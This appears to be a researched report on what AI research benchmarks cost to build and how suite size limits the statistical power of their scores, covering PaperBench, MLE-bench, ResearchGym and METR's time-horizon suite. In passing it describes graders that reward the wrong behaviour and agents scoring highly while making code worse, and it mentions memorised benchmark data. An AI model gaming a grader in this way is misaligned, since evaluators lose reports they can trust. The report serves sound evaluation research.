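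In *Trustees of Boston University*, Open Philanthropy announces a grant of $756,396 over two years to the project's two leaders for evaluating language models at academic machine learning research. That is about $63,000 for each of the 12 tasks, but it is a poor estimate of what a task cost, since the grant may have paid for other research, and Google and a Viennese science fund also supported the work. Still, the grant suggests that a university project producing a dozen tasks can need a budget close to that of the expensive version of the 20-task suite.

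Little of that money can have been spent on AI models. The agent runs that Edwards and colleagues report cost about $2,200 in model fees. They estimate that the whole project, including preliminary and failed runs, used four to five times as much computing as the paper reports. If model fees rose in proportion, the total was around $10,000.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that is now Coefficient Giving, supported similar projects elsewhere. It recommended $863,143 for a Princeton benchmark of AI research and development. It also said that a Stanford project evaluating how well models come up with machine learning research ideas was due to receive $880,000 over two years. The largest of these grants was $1.7 million over two years to the Center for Open Science, for a benchmark of how well models evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research. These budgets are for whole projects, and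 the announcements don't list the cost of building tasks separately.

Smaller teams may have to do without human baselines. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests web agents on 110 tasks in office software such as document and spreadsheet editors. The team estimated that one human attempt at every task would take 330 hours and cost $4,950 at $15 an hour, before recruitment platform fees. They skipped a controlled baseline and estimated task times from the editing history of documents their annotators had already made while building the tasks, which cost almost nothing extra. If the tasks had required machine learning experts at $100 an hour, the baseline would have cost $33,000.

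### What builders save by reusing material

The cheapest source of human results to compare with an AI agent's is a competition that has already taken place. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, into tasks for AI agents. The competitions had offered almost $2 million in prizes, an average of about $26,000 each. Each came with a ranking of the people who had entered, which OpenAI got for free. If 1,000 teams had each spent ten hours on one competition, reproducing that effort at $100 an hour would cost $1 million.

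The OpenAI team started with 5,673 Kaggle competitions, excluded those organized by Kaggle users, which were less carefully vetted, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. At least two machine learning engineers screened each of the final 75. Kaggle often keeps its test data secret, so the team made new test sets for many tasks, and it wrote grading code for all of them. Screening was probably a small part of the work. At 15 minutes per competition, a first look at all 586 would take about 147 hours, or less than two hours for each task in the final suite.

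The disadvantage is that successful solutions to many of the competitions are online. To test whether this mattered, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognize. GPT-4o won medals at almost the same rate, 8.4 percent with the new descriptions and 8.5 percent with the originals. This is good evidence that GPT-4o didn't rely on recognizing the competitions, but later models may have been trained on more of the solutions or memorized them better. In an early experiment, GPT-4's base model reproduced several rows of one competition's data from memory.

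The human comparison is also less exact than one based on paid baselines. Kaggle contestants often have weeks or months, while the agents had 24 hours and could use techniques that didn't exist when some of the competitions took place. The rankings don't include the hours contestants worked, so evaluators can't use them to calculate a time horizon.

Competitions at research conferences are closer to real research, but few are suitable. For *MLRC-Bench*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) found seven, on problems such as making a model forget part of its training data. They rejected others because new models had largely solved the problem, the data was missing, or the judging was subjective. On their scale, the organizers' starting solution scores 0 and the best human entry scores 100. When they couldn't use the original test data, they made a new test set and reran the winning solution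 on it if that solution was available.

The top teams usually had to publish reports on their methods, though not always their code. These reports spoil the tasks only to the extent that knowing the idea helps an agent. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o ideas from the best entries and papers. Its average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5, so in early 2025 knowing the idea was not much help. A model that is better at turning ideas into working code could benefit much more, so the same reports may become more of a problem over time.

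Tasks built from published papers come with a known solution. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took the code for five award-winning papers from 2025, removed the new method from each, and asked agents to invent one at least as good. GPT-5 and a set of filters narrowed 1,387 papers to 90, and people chose the final five. If each of the 90 took an hour to assess, selection took 18 hours per task.

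The team also put each removed method back to check that it still produced roughly the paper's results, then searched the remaining material for hints about the method. Garikaparthi and colleagues call reliable grading the main bottleneck in adding tasks, because every scoring program has to follow the original paper's procedure exactly. Reusing papers therefore saves much of $d$ but less of $g$.

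These tasks stop being a fair test once models have trained on the papers. The team chose papers that probably appeared after the tested models' training data ended, but newer models may have trained on them. The human comparison is a published result, which is likely to be better than a typical expert's attempt because researchers seldom publish methods that fail. Even so, in one run, an agent using GPT-5 beat the method that the team had removed.

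The way builders convert such a result into a score can also mislead. ResearchGym divides the agent's score by the paper's. If the starting code reaches 78 percent accuracy, the paper 82 and the agent 76, the agent's normalized score is 76/82, or 0.93, although it made the starting code worse. On a scale that sets the starting code at 0 and the paper at 1, the agent would score −0.5. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that agents could score above 0.9 on one task while doing worse than the code they started with.

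RExBench's tasks remain more original because the experts wrote new solutions and stored them privately. One of the papers it uses tested whether language models can learn invented words from a definition. RExBench's extension of that paper asks the agent to give new meanings to existing English words and test whether common words are harder to relearn than rare ones. The team reused the paper, its code and much of its data, but knew of no published version of the extension. Three of the 12 tasks build on code from team members' own projects, so they probably needed less time to understand it.

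The RExBench team had to choose narrow questions with definite numerical answers so that grading could be automatic. It judged success against the experts' results and didn't have other people attempt the tasks, so the benchmark can show whether an agent gets the right answer, but not how its speed or success rate compares with a person's.

Reusing familiar datasets saves even more work. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) contains 13 tasks for research agents. According to the list in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), they include predicting house prices, classifying images from the CIFAR-10 collection and playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents have to improve on a solution that comes with the task. Students and researchers have published many solutions to problems like these, so a high score is weak evidence of original research. Garikaparthi and colleagues also criticize the suite for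 having no human baselines.

Another way to save is to reuse only the topic. *MLR-Bench* (2025) took 201 tasks from workshops at machine learning conferences and had an AI judge score the resulting papers, so nobody had to write a reference solution or scoring function for each task. But Zhang and colleagues found that a model's ratings of how innovative an idea was did not match how well the idea worked, so an AI judge's scores may not identify the best research. *EXP-Bench* (2025) drew its tasks from published research through a partly automated process, and Kirgis and colleagues count 51 source papers.

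The main suites compare as follows:

| Suite | Tasks | Who prepared them | Reused material | Human comparison | Hours or funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RExBench | 12 | University researchers | Papers and their code | None beyond the experts' own solutions | Hours undisclosed; $756,396 grant to the team |
| InnovatorBench | 20 | 13 annotators | Papers | Reproduced results of the paper | 3 days to 2 weeks per task |
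| ResearchGym | 5, with 39 parts | University and company researchers | Papers, code and scoring methods | The paper's own method | Unknown |
| MLRC-Bench | 7 | University and company researchers | Conference competitions | Best competition entry | Unknown |
| MLE-bench | 75 | OpenAI staff | Kaggle competitions | Competition rankings | Unknown |
| MLGym | 13 | Meta and university researchers | Standard datasets and games | None | Unknown |

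### What AI companies pay for similar tasks

AI companies buy tasks on a much larger scale to train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Training tasks need the same parts as evaluation tasks, including instructions, starting materials and a reliable grader. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes experts who design such tasks, write expected solutions and help with rubrics, which is much the same work evaluators pay for.

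Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, asked 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about this market. Several agreed that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. Contracts often total hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a quarter.

The usual price is far below the $8,500 to $44,500 per task in the 20-task budget, partly because many training tasks share an expensive environment, such as a copy of a website. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a typical copy at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. If one copy supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each. Research tasks rarely share so much, because each one tends to need its own data, code and scoring function.

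Suppliers can also sell the same task to several companies. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much. An evaluator who wants a private task needs exclusive rights. If a shared task costs $2,000, an exclusive one would cost roughly $8,000 to $10,000, close to the average in the cheap version of the budget.

Training tasks can also require less human work. Buyers want a model to succeed at least occasionally, for example once in 64 or 128 attempts, because it can't learn from a task it always fails. That success also shows the task is possible. Evaluators can't rely on this check, because a useful evaluation includes tasks that no current model can do. Kwa says METR mostly makes tasks that models may manage in one or two years. People have to show that those tasks can be solved.

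These prices come from a secretive market and are mostly for tasks in ordinary software and office work. Tasks based on original machine learning research may cost more, but perhaps few are sold on the open market, since AI companies employ the relevant experts and can build them in-house. However, Kourabi and Patel report that Google DeepMind has been especially interested in buying tasks related to machine learning.

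A company might pay several hundred dollars more for a carefully checked task because a faulty grader that rewards the wrong behavior wastes all the computing used to train on the task and may make the model worse. According to Barber and Denain, Mechanize, which sells software engineering tasks and so benefits from this argument, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* bases its reasoning on the length of a model's attempts. An attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50 at $15 per million tokens, and Mechanize expected attempts to become about five times as long within a year. At $7.50 for each longer attempt, $2,400 would pay for 320 attempts.

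Evaluators have to compete with these buyers for experts. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training tasks outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to 1. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, so paying more would not necessarily produce good tasks quickly.

Kwa pointed out that evaluators would need more realistic tasks than the ones companies train on to avoid overestimating models. But evaluators have far less money to build them. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, while METR's updated suite has 228. However, an evaluator needs far fewer tasks and can spend more on each. The expensive version of the 20-task suite costs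 less than $1 million in total, though its average task costs more than 20 times the usual top price for a training task.

Some of that extra money could go toward realism, such as messier data or less precise instructions. Both make grading harder, so $g$ would rise along with $d$. The builders could recover part of the cost by selling the finished tasks to an AI company, but the tasks would no longer be a fair test of any model trained on them.

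## How suite size limits what scores can show

A 20-task suite costs $890,000 in the expensive version of the budget, and it might still be too small to show which of two AI systems is better at research. Suppose one system averages 0.50 across the 20 tasks and another averages 0.42. The first may be more capable, or the builders may by chance have chosen tasks that suit it. *Statistical power* is the probability that an evaluation detects a real difference of a given size, and it depends heavily on the number of tasks.

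### The smallest difference a suite can detect

When two systems attempt the same tasks, evaluators can subtract one system's score from the other's on each task and average the differences. If the differences across $n$ tasks have a standard deviation of $s$, their average has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of $s/\sqrt{n}$.

Evaluators usually call a result statistically significant if the average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because two equally good systems would end up that far apart only 5 percent of the time. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the evaluation would detect it only about half the time, since bad luck would push the observed difference below the threshold as often as good luck kept it above. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The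 smallest difference that a suite detects with 80 percent power is therefore

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{2.8\,s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version. For scores between 0 and 1 and an assumed $s$ of 0.3, the formula gives:

| Number of tasks | Suite of this size | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
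| 7 | RE-Bench | 0.32 |
| 20 | PaperBench | 0.19 |
| 100 | RECLAIM | 0.08 |

A suite of 20 tasks is much too small to reliably detect a difference between scores of 0.50 and 0.42. A suite of seven would miss a true difference of 0.20 more than half the time.

Because of the square root, halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many tasks. Leaving out shared costs, each extra task in the 20-task budget costs $7,500 to $37,000, so going from 20 tasks to 80 would add between $450,000 and $2.2 million. Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, roughly the number needed to detect a three-point difference on a 100-point scale when $s$ is one third. Builders can often reach that number with exam questions, but a thousand research tasks would cost $7.5 million to $37 million.

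The formula also understates the smallest detectable difference for very small suites. Evaluators don't know $s$ and have to estimate it from the same seven differences, which may be unusually close together by chance. Correcting for this means raising the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.45, which increases the smallest detectable difference with seven tasks from 0.32 to about 0.38. If evaluators keep 1.96, two equally good systems will appear to differ about 10 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. With 20 tasks, the correction increases the smallest detectable difference only from 0.19 to 0.20.

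The formula also assumes that the average follows a bell curve. This is nearly true of an average over hundreds of tasks, but in a suite of seven, going from complete failure to complete success on one task moves the average by 0.14.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 pass/fail questions and counted how often the confidence intervals contained the true success rate. With 100 questions, the standard 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and less often in smaller evaluations. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the evaluation's own results, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

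The standard method fails when a system gets every question wrong, because it gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples. For a system that fails all seven tasks in a suite, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 35 percent, so the failures are weak evidence that the system can't do research of that kind.

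### Variation between tasks and variation between runs

An AI agent's score can vary because some tasks suit it better than others, and because it does better on some attempts than on others at the same task. Let $T$ be the variance between tasks in the agent's true average score, and $V$ the variance between runs of the same task. If the agent attempts each of $n$ tasks $k$ times, the standard error of its overall score is

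$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{T + V/k}{n}}.$$

Extra runs reduce only the part that comes from $V$. Extra tasks reduce both.

Published error bars often cover only one kind of variation. Starace and colleagues reported PaperBench scores of 21.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a standard error of 0.8, and 13.2 percent for o1, with a standard error of 0.3. In their breakdown by type of requirement, they say the errors are across seeds, meaning repeated runs. Claude's overall error fits this. Its three runs through the 20 papers averaged 18.2, 21.7 and 19.6 percent, which gives a standard error of 0.8 by the method they use for individual papers. The same calculation for o1 also gives 0.8, so the reported 0.3 seems too small even for variation between runs.

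Their full results include every agent's score on every paper, from which anyone can calculate the error across papers:

| Agent | Average of the per-paper scores | Quoted error | Error across papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.8% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| o1 | 13.2% | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Claude's per-paper scores average slightly less than the headline 21.0 percent. The quoted errors estimate how much the score would change if the agent attempted the same 20 papers again, while the errors across papers estimate how much it would change if OpenAI had drawn a different 20 from the same pool. Someone who wants to know how well an agent replicates machine learning research in general needs the errors across papers, which are two to six times as large here.

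Claude's average lead over o1 is 6.6 points, with an interval of 2.5 to 10.7, which excludes zero. Their separate 95 percent intervals across papers overlap, at 15.6 to 24.0 percent for Claude and 9.7 to 16.8 percent for o1. But the two agents tended to do well on the same papers, with a correlation of about 0.45 between their scores, so a draw of easy papers would have helped both. Taking the difference paper by paper removes much of this shared luck.

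For this reason, Miller recommends comparing systems question by question, which adds no expense. On PaperBench, this reduces the standard error of Claude's lead from 2.6 points to 2.0. Getting the same improvement from a larger suite would take about 36 papers instead of 20.

The paper-by-paper differences between these two agents have a standard deviation of 0.09, so PaperBench could detect a difference between them as small as about 5.5 points, compared with 19 points under the assumed standard deviation of 0.3. Both agents scored low on most papers, which left little room for large differences, so comparisons between stronger agents may be less precise.

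Error bars calculated across papers also don't account for the choice of supporting software. Claude scored highest with the first version of the agents' software, but o1 scored highest with the second. If OpenAI had tried only one version, it would have missed this change even with a suite of 1,000 papers.

### Whether 8,316 requirements make up for 20 papers

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is a small number but argue that focusing on it can be misleading, because the rubrics test agents on thousands of individual requirements. This argument would be good if the requirements were independent, but an agent that misunderstands a paper's method will probably fail many of that paper's requirements at once.

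Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. They divide the number of interviews by the *design effect*,

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of people per household and $\rho$ is the correlation between the answers of people who live together. For PaperBench, $m$ is the average number of requirements per paper, 416, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two requirements for the same paper. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 42.5, and the 8,316 requirements are worth about as much as 196 independent ones.

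Writing longer rubrics would hardly help. As $m$ grows, the number of equivalent independent requirements approaches the number of papers divided by $\rho$, which is 200 in this example. The OpenAI team could not have passed that limit by writing more requirements for the same 20 papers, but adding 20 more papers would have doubled it.

The per-paper results suggest that the real correlation is closer to 0.05. If every requirement had equal weight, 400 independent requirements would produce the 2.0-point error in Claude's score. The o1 results imply nearly the same number of requirements.

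The rubrics still improve precision a great deal. If the team had graded each paper pass or fail and an agent had passed a fifth of them, the standard error would have been about nine points instead of two. If all 8,316 requirements had been independent, it would have been less than half a point. The team's argument is therefore partly right, but PaperBench is much closer in precision to a test with a few hundred questions than to one with thousands.

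Clustering affects ordinary benchmarks too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that adjusting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score. But the adjustment needs many clusters to work well. Bowyer and colleagues found that even adjusted confidence intervals were too narrow in small evaluations, and PaperBench has only 20 clusters.

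### More tasks or more runs

A builder with a fixed budget has to choose between building more tasks and running each task more often. Suppose that a task costs $C$ to build and a run costs $R$, including grading. A suite of $n$ tasks with $k$ runs each then costs $B = n(C + kR)$, so the builder can afford $n = B/(C + kR)$ tasks. Putting this into the formula for the standard error gives

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{(C + kR)(T + V/k)}{B} = \frac{CT + RV + kRT + CV/k}{B}.$$

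Only the last two terms in the numerator depend on $k$. The first of them grows with the number of runs and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting $kRT = CV/k$ gives the best number of runs per task:

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{CV}{RT}}.$$

Builders should therefore do more runs per task when tasks are expensive, runs are cheap, or an agent's results vary a lot from run to run. On PaperBench, $V$ was about 0.7 times $T$ for Claude and 1.3 times $T$ for o1, so it is reasonable to assume the two are equal. TasteVal's tasks cost about $31,000 each, counting design labor and human runs, and a run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282. With these costs and $V$ equal to $T$, the best number of runs per task is between ten and eleven.

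That answer applies to a suite that will test only one model. If the suite will test several, they all share the tasks, but every extra run has to be repeated for each model, so $R$ becomes the total cost of running each model once. With 12 models, that total is $3,384, and the best number of runs falls to three.

Suppose the total budget for building the suite and testing those 12 models is $500,000. With three runs per task, the builder can afford 12 tasks. With ten runs, the builder can afford fewer than eight, and the standard error of each model's score is about 14 percent larger than with three runs. With one run, the builder can afford 14 tasks, but the standard error is about 12 percent larger than with three. The exact number of runs therefore matters less than avoiding extremes.

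Evaluators who use an existing suite can't change $n$, and extra runs soon add little. Even unlimited runs would have reduced the error across papers in Claude's PaperBench score only from 2.0 points to 1.8. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, but unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6.

### METR's confidence intervals

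In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said that METR had built its original suite with the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because creating good tasks from scratch is so expensive.

The contributor's own analysis showed that few tasks could be removed from the suite without making the results unreliable. METR's data suggested that AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month before 2030. Using only the fully private HCAST tasks, the contributor first estimated mid-2039. A METR researcher suspected that removing the easiest tasks had made this estimate very noisy, and the contributor agreed and revised it to mid-2030.

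The paper's author attributed the noise to two effects. First, cutting 170 tasks to 32 widens the error bars by a factor of about $\sqrt{170/32}$, or 2.3. Second, removing the very short SWAA tasks also removes every model from before GPT-4, because those models fail everything else. That leaves a third of the original date range, which triples the error in the trend's slope. Together, they widen the error bars by a factor of 6.9. When the author tried a similar restriction, the 80 percent interval for the date of a one-month horizon ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

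While developing the suite, METR made an early version of its graph using only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of one another. Extending that trend by one year gave horizons anywhere from 30 minutes to two years. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to fix this. They take a person a few seconds each, but they did more to establish the long-run trend than many of the expensive tasks.

METR uses a bootstrap to calculate the interval for one model. A program draws families of similar tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts at each task, and fits a time horizon to the result. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the horizons from many such draws. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 80 families among the 228 tasks and explains that tasks in large families count for less, so a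 family of 16 similar tasks has four times the weight of a single task.

The interval is widest for the best models, because few tasks are hard enough to show where they begin to fail. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes with an interval of 110 to 1,268, so the upper bound was 4.4 times the estimate. On the enlarged suite, METR estimated 320 minutes with an interval of 170 to 729, so the upper bound fell to 2.3 times the estimate. The suite had grown by only a third, but it had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for measuring a model near the top of the range.

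Opus 4.5's successor reached the top of the new suite within weeks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but when it left out the 34 tasks that are public, the estimate fell by 40 percent, to just over seven hours. Nearly all of this came from four RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
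|---|---|---|
| Turning GPT-2 into a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Solving coding contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling Law Experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing scrambled word representations | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that Opus 4.6 had not trained on these tasks. The model is also good at other optimization tasks, which makes such training a less likely explanation for its result. METR thinks the result mostly illustrates how much a few tasks can matter in a suite of this size. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by no more than 10 percent.

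The confidence interval leaves out error from the choice of curve, because the bootstrap resamples tasks but always fits the same kind of curve. On that curve, a capable model almost never fails a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and fitting those failures flattens the curve, which raises the estimated horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its scores had improved. Other reasonable curves lower the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent.

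Errors in the human times also affect the estimated horizons. METR found that 80 percent of individual human runs were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of estimates were within a factor of four. The longest tasks in a suite probably include many whose lengths were overestimated by chance, which would exaggerate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30 percent, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60 percent reduction. Most of these alternatives still give a horizon inside the published interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

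High reliability is harder still to measure. A main author of the time-horizon paper, writing for METR, estimated that finding the length of task at which a system succeeds 99 percent of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A system that fails 1 percent of the time has only about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tasks, so a perfect score would be good evidence that its failure rate is below 1 percent. At $7,500 to $37,000 per task, 300 eight-hour tasks for just one range of lengths would cost between $2.3 million and $11 million.

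The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2 percent of them were broken, no system could score above 98 percent, and METR would estimate a 99 percent time horizon of zero for every model.

### The dispute over adding long tasks

Critics have argued since late 2025 that METR's results depend on too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. If a model succeeds at about half of 14 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 13 percentage points.

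By April 2026, the shortage had moved to longer tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* noted that Opus 4.6 succeeded at 98 percent of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and argued that these results add almost nothing to what METR knows about the model's limit. The time-horizon formula supports this, because the information a task provides about a model's horizon is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.02 at 98 percent, so the 82 short tasks together provide about as much information as six longer tasks at even odds.

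The critics thought the problem would be easy to fix. They wrote that METR had the money, so it should add tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. They predicted that without them METR could not show that Anthropic's next model, Mythos, was significantly better than Opus 4.6.

LawrenceC, who works at METR, agreed that the shortage was a problem and that the suite could not accurately measure Opus 4.6's horizon. LawrenceC wrote that METR was working on longer tasks, but that money was only part of the difficulty and that models had partly solved MirrorCode before it was finished.

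Another commenter said that several researcher-years had gone into the baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench, and that the set was still incomplete. This labor is distinct from the $150,000 or more that METR spent on baselining. Recruiting experts, checking their recordings and deciding which runs to count takes time from the few people who also design tasks and test new models. A larger budget could pay for more runs immediately, but METR would still have to find and train staff to manage them.

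The commenter also expected very long tasks to become less realistic as they became more expensive, since most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained. They thought METR could plausibly tell whether AI was making researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon was above 200 hours.

The critics were right about the shortage, but the replies give good reasons to doubt that money alone could have fixed it quickly. At the rates in the earlier example, designing 20 tasks of 40 hours each and getting three successful baselines for each would cost about $760,000, which a well-funded organization could afford. Yet METR didn't add much longer tasks until November 2026, seven months after the exchange, and it had to estimate how long they would take people. Adding tasks averages out independent errors, but if METR's estimates are all too high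 for the same reason, more tasks with estimated lengths won't correct them.

The critics also complained that METR's intervals are too wide to separate models that obviously differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap substantially. LawrenceC replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for both models, so the differences between models are generally significant. This is the same effect as in the comparison of Claude and o1 on PaperBench. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so its graph doesn't show how precise a comparison between two models would be. LawrenceC accepted that METR needed a better way to present the uncertainty.

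### What wide intervals can still support

Large measurement errors have little effect on a long-run trend when the growth is much larger than the errors. If time horizons double every seven months for six years, they grow by a factor of more than 1,200. Suppose that METR measured the first model's horizon correctly but overestimated the last one's by a factor of two. The doubling time calculated from those two points would be 6.4 months instead of seven.

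The same error matters much more over a single year. If the true doubling time is seven months, a final measurement that is twice the true value gives an estimate of 4.4 months, and one that is half the true value gives an estimate of nearly 17. Claims that progress has recently sped up or slowed down therefore need much more precise measurements than the claim that it has been exponential for years.

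METR's revision of its suite partly tests this. When METR combined its new estimates with the old ones for models from before 2023, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days. But the trends since 2023 and since 2024 became noticeably steeper, with the doubling time since 2024 falling from 109 days to 89. The two suites share many tasks and the earliest estimates were the same, so the long-run figure had less room to change than it would have with entirely new tasks.

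Individual horizons are less certain than the trend. When Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was four hours and 49 minutes, the METR author who discussed the 99 percent horizon said the true figure could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10 or 20 percent better than the previous best. A claim that one model's horizon is ten times another's is much safer, because errors have usually been about a factor of two in either direction.

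In the discussion of the HCAST contributor's notes, a METR researcher ranked the organization's claims by how confident it was in them. It was most confident that horizons on its tasks had grown roughly exponentially, then in the exact doubling time, then in the horizons of individual models. It was least confident about how far any of this applies to real software work. A larger suite of the same kind would make the first three claims more precise. Even thousands more tasks would not show how far the results apply to real work if they all differed from it in the same way.

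## Using AI to help build tasks

Experts' time is the main cost of a research suite, so builders have tried to give some of the work to AI. An early example is SUPER, which is about getting other researchers' code to run. According to *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), experts wrote 45 of its problems and supplied solutions, while GPT-4o generated another 604 from the introductory files of code repositories.

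METR also used Claude to write many of its SWAA tasks, according to a co-author of the METR paper, who listed this among the tasks' problems in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. But those tasks take a person a few seconds each, so METR could have checked all 66 in about an hour.

OpenAI had less success using AI to write rubrics. In early 2025, Starace and colleagues found o1 excellent at understanding and summarizing papers, but it could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish, even after extensive work on the prompts. Its drafts were also hard to review and improve. The average PaperBench rubric has 416 leaves, so checking a draft at five minutes per leaf would take about 35 hours, perhaps as long as writing one. The team thought it more promising for people and models to write rubrics together, or for models to critique human-written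 rubrics.

AI help saves little time if checking a draft takes as long as writing it. To avoid this, later builders have automated the checks too, or chosen tasks that are easy to check.

### From a dataset to a task

Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Smith*, built a pipeline that turns public datasets into machine learning competitions with no human work. GPT-5 plays three roles in turn:

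1. The Brainstormer explores a dataset and proposes up to three prediction problems. It can use only labels that are in the data or follow directly from it.
2. The Designer writes the task description, a script that splits the data into training and test sets, a scoring function, a sample submission and tests.
3. The Refactor rewrites all of this into a standard format.

Programs check that the files exist and the scripts run. An AI reviewer looks for missing information, leaked answers and shortcuts. Finally, an AI agent attempts the task in up to ten steps to confirm that it can get a meaningful score and that better methods score higher.

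The pipeline produced 807 tasks from 300 datasets, and 606 (75 percent) passed every check. The average cost was $0.78 per task. If that average excludes rejected tasks, and they cost the same to produce, the cost per accepted task rises to about $1.04. Preparing a task took seven minutes, plus a trial run that usually lasted less than ten.

These tasks have no reference solutions or human baselines, so their scores can rank AI systems but can't show how the systems compare with an expert.

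*ML-AutoResearch* comes closer to research because it starts from research topics and asks the agent to improve on a working method. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 topics in batches, with instructions not to repeat earlier ones. For each topic, it described a task and named a suitable dataset. A program searched Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, for the closest match and gave GPT-5 a few sample rows so its code would fit the real data. GPT-5 then wrote the starting code and the scoring script.

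Next, GPT-5 attempted each task once. If the attempt crashed or produced no valid score, GPT-5 either repaired the code using the error messages or started again. The builders found that mixing the two worked best, because repeated repairs tended to preserve a bad design and repeated restarts threw away useful work. Of the 1,000 topics, 914 had a usable dataset and 555 became working tasks, meaning only that they ran and returned a number. Again, no human reviewed the tasks to check whether that number measured anything worthwhile.

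Several other projects combine automatic construction with some human checking:

| Project | Starting material | Human checking |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-Smith | Kaggle datasets | None |
| ML-AutoResearch | Topics proposed by GPT-5 | None |
| OpenMLE-Gym | Kaggle datasets and competitions, and existing suites | People picked 156 of the 5,758 tasks by hand |
| MLExpert | Past Kaggle competitions | A final review for faulty labels and scoring |
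| Replica | 100 well-known papers | People inspected every task |

OpenMLE-Gym, described in *Frontis-MA1* (2026), is by far the largest of these task collections. It includes 3,362 tasks from an extended version of the MLE-Smith pipeline and 2,240 from Kaggle competitions, whose organizers had already defined the problem and chosen a scoring method. After the scoring function is tested, a language model judges each task on five criteria, such as whether a trivial rule could solve it, and the builders keep only tasks with the highest recommendation. *MLExpert* (2026) also converts competitions, using several AI agents to build, test and repair the tasks before people review them.

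Most of these projects make tasks for training models, where a few hundred bad tasks among 5,758 may do little harm. Builders of evaluations have to check each task more carefully, because two bad tasks in a suite of 20 make a tenth of the score meaningless. Garikaparthi and colleagues used a model to help shortlist the papers for ResearchGym, but wrote the task descriptions by hand.

### Reference solutions and rubrics

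A model can write a reference solution along with the task. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) does this for command-line tasks. When the builders asked a model for everything at once, the quality was uneven and the tasks were too simple, because the model focused on code details. Results improved when one model planned the task and another wrote the instructions, files, tests and solution from the plan. A task that fails its checks goes back for up to three rounds of repair.

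A solution that passes the tests is consistent with them, but both can contain the same mistake. Suppose a model writes a task about detecting tumors in new patients, but its script puts scans of the same patient in both the training and test sets. The reference solution and an agent's solution would both score well by recognizing patients. The fault wouldn't cause a crash, but an expert in medical imaging would probably look for it early.

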